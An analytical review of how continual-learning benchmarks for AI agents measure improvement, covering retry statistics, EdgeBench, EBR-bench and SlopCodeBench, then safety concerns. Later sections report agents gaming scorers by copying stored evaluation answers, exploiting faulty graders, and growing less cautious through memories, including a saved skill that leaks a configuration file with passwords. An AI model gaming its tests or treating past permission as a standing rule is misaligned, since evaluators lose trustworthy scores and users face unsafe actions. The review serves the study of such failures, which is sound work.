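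The search score is the agent's best score so far, averaged over the whole time limit. The best score counts as zero until the agent submits a working model. With a 30-minute limit, an agent that submits a model scoring 75 after ten minutes and never improves on it gets a search score of 75 × 20/30 = 50. Submitting the same model after five minutes would raise this to 62.5.

The table gives the gains from keeping state, in points out of 100.

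| Model | First working model | Search | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| Opus 5 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |

Every search gain was positive, but most of the benefit came from starting sooner. Kimi K3 produced its first working model after 9.5 minutes with its state and 18.7 minutes without it. For models that score around 70, that head start is worth about 21 points, roughly Kimi's entire search gain. When the researchers started the clock at the first working model, only Sonnet 4.6 kept a clear advantage. When they also subtracted that first model's score, no agent had an advantage.

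The stateless agents mostly caught up. The stateful runs led by an average of 24 points across the five agents a quarter of the way through the time limit, and by about one point at the end. Sonnet's final gain was larger, but it came mostly from two of the nine task groups, and its median gain was only 1.3 points.

Most of these comparisons used one run of each kind. The researchers repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its search gain varied by up to 7.1 points. They call this variation small relative to the overall effects, but it is larger than the model's average search gain.

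To test whether relevant content mattered, the researchers started every task in a fresh session and passed on only short written lessons. Agents received lessons from earlier tasks in the same sequence, lessons from an unrelated sequence, or no lessons. Compared with no lessons, relevant lessons improved Sonnet's final models by 14.7 points and unrelated lessons improved them by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points.

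So the benefit for these two models apparently didn't depend on lessons about the particular data. But the unrelated lessons also came from forecasting work and may have contained useful general advice. A set of meaningless lessons of equal length would help test this. The experiment covered only four tasks, with one run of each, so it can't rule out a moderate advantage for relevant lessons.

In individual runs, relevant lessons both helped and hurt. In a solar-power task, earlier lessons suggested looking for a pattern that repeated every 96 readings. The agent checked the new data, found a pattern that repeated about every 288 readings, and adjusted its model. Its first model had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with unrelated lessons, but by the end the errors were closer, at 0.41 and 0.48.

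On an electricity task, Sonnet's lessons described a dataset that looked almost identical and named the best model so far. Sonnet adopted that approach and had a working model in 9 minutes, compared with 21 minutes when it had unrelated lessons. But its final error was 0.588, higher than the 0.543 with unrelated lessons and the 0.538 with no memory. The lessons seem to have made Sonnet settle on one approach too early.

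Opus 5 drew a sensible lesson but applied it too strictly. After missing a deadline because it had started with a long experiment, it wrote a rule to submit a working model within about three minutes, before any tuning. It submitted on time from then on, but on a later task it trained one modest model on part of the data and made only two valid submissions. The stateless copy made eight, combined eleven models and scored 0.998, compared with the stateful agent's 0.978. Other jobs were competing for the same computer during these runs, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

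## Learning from experience versus having more attempts

The longer an agent works on a problem, the better its best result usually gets, even if it learns nothing. Some of the improvement may come simply from trying again, and some from feedback on the last try, such as an error message that points to the faulty line. Some may also come from knowledge the agent picked up on other problems, the only one of the three that can improve its first attempt at a new problem.

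### The value of another try

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and learns nothing between tries. It fails twice in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so it has a 36% chance of solving the task within two tries. With ten tries, its chance is 89%.

These figures are for tasks that are all equally hard. An agent that always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but it gains nothing from retrying. If the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, a second try adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to its chance of solving that task. Averaged over all tasks, the gain ranges from zero to p(1 − p), where p is the average of the pᵢ. With p = 0.2, a second try adds at most 16 percentage points.

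A tester needs several scores to tell the three sources apart. In this invented example, each row gives the number of tasks solved out of 100.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One try, memory wiped | 20 |
| Two tries, with no feedback except that the first one failed | 33 |
| Two tries, with an explanation of the first failure | 45 |
| One try at 100 new tasks of equal difficulty, after practice on the old ones | 30 |

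Here, trying again is worth 13 tasks and the explanation another 12. Knowledge from the old tasks is worth 10 on the new ones.

### Five levels of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, has 120 "ladders", each a series of five assignments in one job. In one ladder, the agent supports a team whose chip uses an old version of an open-source processor core. The agent works out which later bug fixes affect the chip, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old core, prepares a security review and writes a list of known faults for customers. Each later assignment draws on earlier ones.

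A grading agent checks each submission against a list of requirements, about 27 on average, and passes it only if it meets all of them. The agent being tested must pass each level to unlock the next. If it permanently fails a level, it can't attempt the remaining levels, and they count as failures.

The first evaluation covered 17 combinations of model and harness, which kept their memory from one ladder to the next. Each combination did two separate runs through all 120 ladders. In one run, the agent could submit once per level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad category of requirements it had missed, and could revise and resubmit once.

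| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, feedback and one revision | Full ladders, one submission | Full ladders, feedback and one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 24 | 28 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 8 | 23 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 14 | 21 |
| Hermes-Agent, Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7% | 26.7% | 3 | 3 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | 4 | 4 |

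The share of levels passed rose in 16 of the 17 combinations, and the median change was a rise of 5.3 points.

### What the 5.3 points measure

The rise combines the effects of retrying, of feedback and of any lessons from that feedback that the agent used later, so its size doesn't show that the feedback helped. The first level gives the cleanest comparison because every agent attempts it on all 120 ladders. The median rise there was 5.8 points and the largest was 14.2. By the formula above, a second try without feedback could have added as much as 16 to 25 points, depending on the system's starting rate, so retrying could account for the whole rise.

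The true value of a blind retry is probably well below this upper limit because some assignments are much harder than others, so the feedback may have helped a lot. A third run, in which agents could resubmit without feedback, would show how much.

Small improvements also accumulate over a ladder. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each level it attempts passes only 28% of all levels, because each failure ends a ladder. An agent with a 65% chance passes 33%. A five-point improvement at each level can therefore produce a rise about as large as the median.

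Some good work may have failed the first time because of a grading error and passed the second time with little change. One wrong "fail" is enough to reject a submission, and the grading agent agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its errors were independent, it would make at least one on more than half of all submissions with 27 requirements. The errors probably cluster, however, and many would be on work that fails anyway.

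Noise also affects the comparison between the two runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed one fewer first level in the second run than in the first, in both harnesses. A chance to resubmit can't turn a pass into a failure, so its first submissions must have gone worse. The drop could be bad luck, or the agent may have drawn misleading lessons from earlier feedback.

With revisions, Opus 5 also ran for 59 hours instead of 33 and cost $721 instead of $411, partly because it reached more levels.

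None of these results shows how much the agents' memories helped. The paper describes a comparison run in which the memory is wiped before each ladder, but its main results don't include one. Comparing against such a run would show how much the agents gained from earlier ladders, but not from earlier levels of the same ladder. To measure that, a tester would have to wipe the agent's memory between levels and leave the files in place.

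### Who reaches the later levels

Locking the later levels makes their pass rates hard to interpret, because an agent only attempts those levels on ladders where it has already done well. Suppose an agent learns nothing and faces 100 ladders. On 50 of them it has a 90% chance of passing each level, and on the other 50 a 30% chance. It passes 60% of its first levels, 75% of the second levels it reaches and 84% of the third. The rise looks like learning, but it happens because the agent has dropped out of most of the hard ladders.

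The same effect distorts comparisons between agents. In the run with revisions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in Hermes-Agent reached the fifth level on 17 ladders and passed it on 16 (94%), while Opus 5 reached it on 40 and passed it on 28 (70%). DeepSeek had the higher success rate, but it reached that level on far fewer ladders, which were probably easier for it.

The published pass rates avoid this problem by counting unreached levels as failures. But a low rate at level five can then mean that the agent failed much earlier, so the rate doesn't measure how well the agent uses long experience either.

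The benchmark's software allows a better test, because a tester can start an agent at any level with prepared files from the earlier levels. If every agent started level four on all 120 ladders, none could skip the hard ladders. The tester could then compare agents that had worked through the earlier levels with agents that had only received the files.

### Twelve hours on one problem

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, tests improvement within a single task. It has 134 tasks, including large software projects, machine-checked proofs, optimisation problems and games, and gives agents at least 12 hours on each. An agent can test its work locally any number of times. It can also submit the work to a separate judge, which scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. The reported score is the agent's best so far, so it can never fall.

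The five models tested differed widely from task to task, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. But averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's score followed a smooth curve almost exactly:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time worked, S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of S_max, and β sets the curve's steepness. The paper explains the curve by supposing that completing each part of a task helps the agent complete others. Progress is then fastest when the agent has completed many parts and still has many left.

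Pure retrying can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent learns nothing and solves each task by luck, at a constant rate of λ per hour. By time t it has solved the task with probability 1 − e^(−λt). If the rates vary across tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/τ, the share of tasks solved is

1 − τ/(τ + t) = 1/(1 + τ/t),

which is EdgeBench's curve with β = 1. Other mixtures of easy and hard tasks give values of β below 1. Rough fits to the published scores at two, four and eight hours give values between about 0.4 and 1.1. A close fit is therefore little evidence that the agents were learning.

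### Continuing or starting again

EdgeBench acknowledges that a rising best score doesn't prove learning, and reports a direct test. Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks under two conditions, with 12 hours per task in each. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and history. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from nothing each time, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

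Both conditions had the same total time, so the 6.9-point difference didn't come from having more time to get lucky. But an agent that starts again loses its unfinished work as well as its knowledge. When a task takes thousands of lines of code, a half-written program is useful even to an agent that doesn't remember writing it. A third condition, in which the agent kept its files but lost its notes and history, would help separate the effect of losing knowledge from the effect of losing work. Three four-hour attempts might also have done better than six two-hour ones, since Opus 4.8's average score on the full benchmark was still rising quickly after two hours.

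One detailed case gives more direct evidence that an agent used its feedback. GPT-5.5 had 12 hours to reproduce the analysis from the first paper to report a detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions and set a new best by at least 0.1 points 27 times. If the submissions had been independent tries of equal quality, the nth would have beaten all earlier ones with probability 1/n, and the expected number of new bests would have been

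1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/224 ≈ 6.

The agent was clearly building on its earlier work, because it used the judge's separate scores for each part of the analysis to choose what to fix. When it saw that its curves for the motion of the source were the main weakness, it concentrated on them and raised that part of the score from 64 to 89 within about an hour. New bests alone wouldn't show this, since random edits could also produce many of them if the agent kept only the ones that helped.

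A longer context helped on EdgeBench too. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one. Froger and colleagues found the opposite when agents worked through a series of separate bugs. Older history is probably more useful when the agent is still working on the same problem.

### Does learning speed double every three months?

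EdgeBench's most striking claim is that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. The paper defines learning speed as

v = best score after two hours − score of the first attempt,

averaged over 18 tasks. The team chose tasks on which different models' first attempts had scored about the same, at around 7 points out of 100, so that newer models wouldn't benefit from simply knowing more at the start. It then plotted the logarithm of v against each model's release date and fitted a straight line to the two leading models at each date. The speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.5. That would be a doubling every 74 days, but the line fitted to all the leading models gives about three months.

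Agents with similar first attempts may still differ in ability. Two programmers might both submit a crude first version, and the more skilled one would then improve it faster without being any better at learning. A model that generates text faster can also get more done in two hours. Scores also stop at 100, so an agent that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points, and the doubling can't continue for long on this scale.

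Newer models seem to make better use of their earlier work, because a larger share of their submissions were new bests. If attempts were independent, that share would fall as the number of submissions rose, but the newer GPT models submitted more often and still had a larger share. So they weren't just making more attempts. To show that learning itself had become eight times faster, the team would have to compare continuous work with restarts for both older and newer models, but it reports that comparison only for Opus 4.8.

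### A board game with no improvement

In the same month, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported almost the opposite result for some of the same models. In EBR-bench, an agent repeatedly plays the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. A game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agents had the rules and a card database, and were told that only the last 20% of their games would count. Over as many as 30 games, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement and stayed far below an expert player's score of 20 objectives out of 21.

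The agents' main weakness was tactical. Enemies and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and can play about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took 2.1 per round, compared with 3.5 for random play, and got fewer than eight rounds a day.

The agents also explored very little. There are 32 basic deck types, and the strongest deck may score twice as much as the weakest. But agents used one type for at least half of their practice games, and some never changed it, so they couldn't find out whether another worked better.

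Even when Epoch AI supplied an experienced player's advice, the models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. So bad notes weren't their only problem. (A later, more detailed guide helped more.)

### Why the two results differ

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took part in both studies, so different models can't explain the conflict. The tests themselves differ in several ways.

| | EdgeBench | EBR-bench |
|---|---|---|
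| What the agent repeats | Submissions to one task | Whole games |
| Feedback | The judge's scores or comments, sometimes hundreds of times | Events in the game; the agent has to discover the scored objectives |
| What it keeps | Files, history and unfinished work | Notes and summarised history |
| Score | Best so far | Average of the last 20% of games in July; now the better of the last two |

The scoring rule alone could make scores rise in one test and stay flat in the other. Suppose an agent that never improves achieves 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 objectives in each game, with equal probability. On average, its best score so far rises from 6 after one game to 7.9 after ten, while its mean score over the last few games stays at 6.

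Continuous work likely beat restarts on EdgeBench because of feedback and saved work. Scoring can't explain the advantage, since both conditions used the best score. On EdgeBench, an agent can change one part of a program, see the new score within minutes and undo the change if it failed. In the board game, each game starts from scratch, and the effects of a bad deck choice may not show until after hours of play.

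More practice probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since 30 games helped no more than ten. Noise is harder to rule out, because Epoch AI ran each model only one to three times at first. Scores also depend on when the harness summarises old history. A later change to this setting moved GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. But the July runs used the setting that turned out to suit GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 better, so the setting doesn't explain their flat scores.

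### Later models do improve

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current methodology page, describes a better control that the group introduced in late July:

learning score = better of the last two games in a long run − better of two games in a two-game run.

The agent in the short run knows that both games count and has no time to practise. Both terms take the better of two games, so luck cancels out on average. For the agent in the example above, each term averages 6.8 and the learning score is zero.

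In July, learning scores were close to zero or negative, but that no longer describes the best models. By October, in one experimental setting, Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives after ten games than in a two-game run. Other leading models achieved two or three more. Opus 5.5 isn't among the three models that Ou says improved almost as much as people, perhaps because its large gain came from a non-standard setting.

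Epoch AI says that more capable models take better notes. In July, Generality Labs, an outside auditor, had found that agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers maintaining notes part of the ability it wants to measure. The prompt did change in August to make it clearer that agents must discover the 21 objectives for themselves, which may have encouraged more exploration.

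The comparison with people is approximate. Thirteen people completed the human study, each playing for up to 60 paid hours. Epoch AI couldn't erase their memories, so it subtracted each person's better score in their first two games from their better score in their last two. The players knew that their early games wouldn't count, which could have lowered those scores and inflated the apparent learning. Epoch AI reviewed the records and found that the players had tried in earnest from the start.

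A high score can also come from one discovery. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single powerful card. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned it because it let players avoid much of the strategy that the benchmark is meant to test. Finding such a card through practice would be learning, though narrow. But Astra could also have spotted it in the card database before its first game, and a high score alone doesn't show which happened.

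Even a large learning score shows improvement only at the five-day opening the agents practised, while full campaigns last 20 to 25 days. Comparing practised and fresh agents on a later part of the campaign would show whether lessons about fatigue and deck-building carry over to situations the practised agents haven't seen.

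## When the score rises and other conduct changes too

An agent can score higher on a benchmark while getting worse in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. In the coding task of Continual Learning Bench, an agent gets a higher reward for fixing a bug in fewer steps. It could learn to skip its own checks, or to add a quick patch that the next programmer has to clean up. Its gain would still rise as long as the hidden tests passed, and the reward, gain and cost that Asawa and colleagues publish for each system would not reveal the problem.

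Let J_r be the agent's expected score under the benchmark's scoring rule, and J_q its expected score under a rule the benchmark leaves out, such as how often the agent asks before deleting files. Between an earlier state A and a later state B, it is quite possible that

J_r(B) > J_r(A) while J_q(B) < J_q(A).

When other conduct changes along with the score, the new conduct may be harmless, a side effect, or a sign that the agent has learned to exploit the scorer. A second, independent check of the same work helps tell these apart.

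| Change | Benchmark's score | Independent check of the same work | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as shorter messages | Higher | Higher | Different, but nobody is worse off |
| Side effect, such as correct but tangled code | Higher | Higher | Worse |
| Exploiting the scorer, such as copying stored answers | Higher | No better | May or may not change |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses "reward hacking" for both exploiting tests and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The two need different remedies, because the gain is false when an agent copies the answers. When an agent writes correct but tangled code, its gain is real, and the benchmark needs another measure to cover code quality.

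### Code that gets harder to extend

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents build programs and then extend them as the requirements grow. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone may have to rewrite much of it. Each checkpoint starts without the earlier conversation, so the agent keeps only the code it has written.

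Besides running hidden tests, Orlanski and colleagues measure two aspects of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. Each function f has a mass of

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f),

where CC, or cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass. Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a CC of 20, and ten functions with 25 lines and a CC of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 100 between them, so erosion is 67%.

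In the paper's evaluation of 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. In one program written by Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem.

Code in human projects also erodes, but less. Across 473 public Python repositories, average erosion was 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' code, and erosion rose over time in 53% of the repositories. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grows five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but that figure is harder to interpret because the steps aren't equal amounts of work. A step is a whole new requirement for the agents and a sampled code change for the humans.

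With a prompt that asked for cleaner code by listing bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where it passed all tests also fell, from 14.8% (29 checkpoints) to 9.2% (18). Someone choosing between the two prompts by test results alone would pick the one that produced worse code.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for newer models:

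| Model and effort setting | Passed the checkpoint's new tests | Passed all tests, old and new | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 32.1% | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 31.6% | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29.6% | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 28.1% | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
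| Fable 5.1, extra high | 27.6% | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Higher test scores evidently don't guarantee better code. Opus 5.5 passed the new tests at four more checkpoints at medium effort than at extra high effort, and cost about a quarter as much, but its medium-effort code was much more eroded. The two quality measures, verbosity and erosion, can also rank models differently. GPT-6 Astra's code is half as verbose as GPT-5.5's but somewhat more eroded.

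These figures are averages over all checkpoints, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse as they extend it. At least one column is also mislabelled or wrong, because the leaderboard lists 89% of GPT-5.5's lines as matching wasteful patterns but puts its verbosity, which by definition includes those lines, at only 32%.

It's also unclear how much erosion hurts the agents' later work. Costs per checkpoint more than doubled from start to finish and core test results fell, but this may be because the later requirements were harder. At the fourth checkpoint, a tester could give one copy of an agent its own code and another copy a cleaner program that does the same things. If the second copy then did better, the difference would be due to the tangled code.

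### Learning to beat the scorer

An agent with memory can discover a flaw in a test once and keep using it, as agents did with the hidden solutions in Froger and colleagues' pilot run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar failure in tests of self-improving agents, which copied the expected answers from earlier evaluation results in their workspace. The cheating was discovered because the agents passed a case, included by accident, that was impossible to pass without cheating.

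False gains like these may be common. *SpecBench* (2026) describes in its appendix an earlier study of agents that repeatedly revise code to make it faster or better. On KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the measure the agents could see without improving the real task. On a second benchmark, of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. The agents may not have cheated this often, since code can also fit a narrow test by accident.

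Held-out tasks don't always expose shortcuts. *Bad Genius* (2026) studies shortcuts that work across a whole benchmark. Suppose a faulty grader accepts any output file with the right name, whatever it contains. An agent that learns this will score higher on unseen tasks too, because the same grader marks them. To detect the shortcut, a tester needs a second version of the benchmark with the same tasks and a different grader. If the agent gains 20 points on the original and 5 on the second version, 15 of the 20 points probably come from the shortcut.

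Outside benchmarks, the score may come from customer ratings, which can also be flawed. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes agents that look through their past work for habits associated with success or user satisfaction and reuse them as shortcuts. For example, a service agent might notice that refunds bring high ratings and start offering them to people who only had a question, which would raise its average rating at the company's expense. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends judging an improvement by evidence independent of the score that produced it. Here, that might mean checking whether customers' problems were solved and what it cost.

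### Less caution after ordinary work

An agent can also become less safe without exploiting anything. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) named the broader problem "misevolution". It found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that agents which made and reused their own tools could introduce security holes. The problem affected even agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model.

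In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experience alone could make agents less safe. Agents did ordinary web or household tasks, stored what they learned, and then received harmful requests. With one memory method, all seven models completed more of the harmful requests on all three safety tests.

They also ran a control that many studies of learning lack, replacing the memories with longer general instructions so that the prompt stayed the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web requests that agents completed with a second memory method.

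| Model | Before practice | With memories of harmless tasks | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

So the content of the memories caused most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because memories of successful tasks contain many examples of acting and none of refusing. When the agents also stored memories of refusals, they completed fewer harmful requests but refused more harmless ones.

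Part of this safety decline comes from an increase in skill. On the household test, in 18% to 39% of the cases where memory turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one, the main reason was that the memory had fixed the format of the agent's output. Without the memory, formatting errors had stopped the agent from carrying out the harmful request.

The problem persists in newer models. *The Memory Trap* (November 2026) tested GPT-5.6 and several Claude models. In one experiment, a user told GPT-5.6 to "prioritize speed here", and the agent wrote a note about it. In later tasks, the note raised the agent's rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons, from 18% to 30%, 15% to 31%, 35% to 49% and 7% to 29%. When the agent had the full transcript of the same session instead of the note, its rates stayed close to those without memory.

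The agent apparently dropped the word "here" when it summarised. Only 22% of GPT-5.6's notes and 6% of the Claude models' notes tied the priority to the original task. When a user gave permission for something, 69% to 94% of the Claude models' notes recorded it as a standing rule, compared with 15% of GPT-5.6's. Turning particular results into general rules made Fable 5's notes so useful in the database task because a fact about a price column also applies to the next question. Permission to skip a check may not apply the next time.

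*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, reaches the same general conclusion, that information that was harmless where the agent learned it can become unsafe when the agent gives it more authority or applies it more widely.

### Useful skills with a harmful step

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured usefulness and harm in the same runs. Agents saved written procedures, called skills, while working through sequences of 18 tasks that alternated between malicious and harmless requests. The agents then did three harmless tasks in a new session, with only the skills carried over.

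In the main example, a user asks the agent to write a script that sends a project's configuration file, which may contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks for the project's standard scripts, and the agent includes the one that leaks the file. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

The study covered 21 combinations of agent and learning method. Learning led agents to complete more harmless tasks during practice in 15 combinations, but also more malicious ones in 17. Harm carried over into the new session in 15 combinations, and in 12 of those the agent also completed more harmless tasks there than an agent without skills. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have rated these 12 as improvements.

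Malicious practice tasks caused most of the carried-over harm. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average harm rate in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. These rates don't show how often the problem would occur in normal use, because the researchers kept only attack patterns that had already produced unsafe skills or harmful results in trials, and ran every agent on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7.

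Their defence removes unsafe steps from new skills and retires skills linked to harm. With two learning methods on one agent, it cut harm in the new session from 21.3% of tasks to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A version of the system based only on usefulness cut harm to 8.0% and raised completion to 72.0%. Across 150 tasks, the full defence prevented six more harmful outcomes than that version but completed 47 fewer tasks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad the six outcomes are.

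Learning can also make agents more careful. In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that, after it fails, writes new instructions such as "confirm before destructive commands". They didn't test the agent's safety, but we have more reason to expect caution from an agent that learns from serious mistakes as well as successes.

### Testing before release

These findings support an argument about how developers test AI systems:

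1. Developers run most safety tests before release, on a fixed version of the agent.
2. After release, a learning agent's state changes with its experience.
3. Some of these changes affect how safely it acts.
4. The tests before release don't cover all the states it can reach.

So passing safety tests before release doesn't show that an agent is still safe months later. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users who are security researchers. Their discussions are legitimate, but after six months the assistant knows far more about attacking software than it did when tested. That example involves updates to the model's weights, but the experiments above show that the third premise also holds for agents whose weights never change.

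The order of learning also matters. Developers can currently make safety training one of the last things that shapes a model, but a learning agent keeps changing after that, in response to users and tasks the developer didn't choose.

People can read an agent's memory when it consists of text, and *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, part of the series by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, favours methods that keep learning in text for as many uses as possible. A reviewer still can't reliably predict from a memory file how the agent will act on it. Reading the file would catch an instruction to send passwords to a stranger, but it is less likely to catch a note that says the user values speed. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, each memory was harmless by itself.

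Developers can also reset the agent by wiping its memory. If the model and harness haven't changed, this restores the version that passed the tests, which is a strong safeguard against lasting drift. But it also removes everything useful the agent has learned, and someone has to notice the problem first. Removing a single bad note loses less of that learning but is less certain to work, because the agent may already have turned the note into a skill or shared it with other agents. Chen and colleagues found little research on whether such repairs last once the agent starts learning again.

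The most direct response is to repeat the safety tests on saved copies of the agent. Zhao and colleagues did this every 20 steps and found that safety declined early and didn't recover. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, proposes a systematic version in which evaluators would put agents through long simulated histories, pause their learning at intervals, and measure both what they can do and what they tend to do.

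Repeated tests work well for one agent with one memory. A company with a million users may have a million copies of an agent, each with a different memory, and can test only a sample. If n randomly chosen copies all pass, the company can be 95% confident that the share of unsafe copies is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, it needs to test about 3,000 copies, which requires access to data that may be private. Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn that small differences in experience might lead to very different behaviour later. They present this as a possibility to investigate, since nobody yet knows how often it happens in real agents.

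The argument therefore shows that safety tests go out of date, but not that learning agents usually become dangerous. Together, the replies are fairly strong for an agent with readable notes and fixed weights, provided that somebody repeats the tests. They are much weaker for an agent that learns by changing its weights, because nobody can read what it has learned, and it is difficult to remove one lesson without affecting the rest.

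### What a benchmark would have to record

Continual learning benchmarks already have most of the machinery they need to detect side effects. Since they run each agent with and without its memory, they can compare other conduct in the same way as scores:

side effect = q(with memory) − q(memory wiped),

where q might be code erosion, the number of files changed outside the task, or the share of risky actions the agent confirms first. The extra edits that DeepSeek v4 Pro made to test files in long sessions are a side effect of this kind.

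These measures should stay separate from the main score, because an average would let faster work offset leaked passwords. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a system that automatically improves the software around a model, treats security as a separate objective and measures it on tasks outside the set used for optimisation. A benchmark could also include a few impossible tasks, since any agent that passes one has probably found a flaw in the scorer.

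A tester can separate willingness from skill by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one that takes the same steps. If the agent completes more of both after practice, it has probably become more capable. If it completes more of the harmful requests but no more of the harmless ones, it has become less cautious. The tester can also use harmless requests that look dangerous to check whether the agent has become too cautious.

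The benchmark should also save each version of the memory and log what the agent retrieves. Mao and colleagues did this, so they could tell whether an agent had written an unsafe skill, retrieved it or followed it. All 21 of their combinations wrote unsafe skills, but six caused no harm in the new session. Those six might still cause harm later if a task calls for the skill.

Ordinary tasks alone would usually miss rare failures. If an agent takes a dangerous action in 1% of tasks, a sequence of 40 tasks will contain no such action about two-thirds of the time. A tester needs about 300 ordinary tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the action at least once, or a smaller set designed to prompt it.
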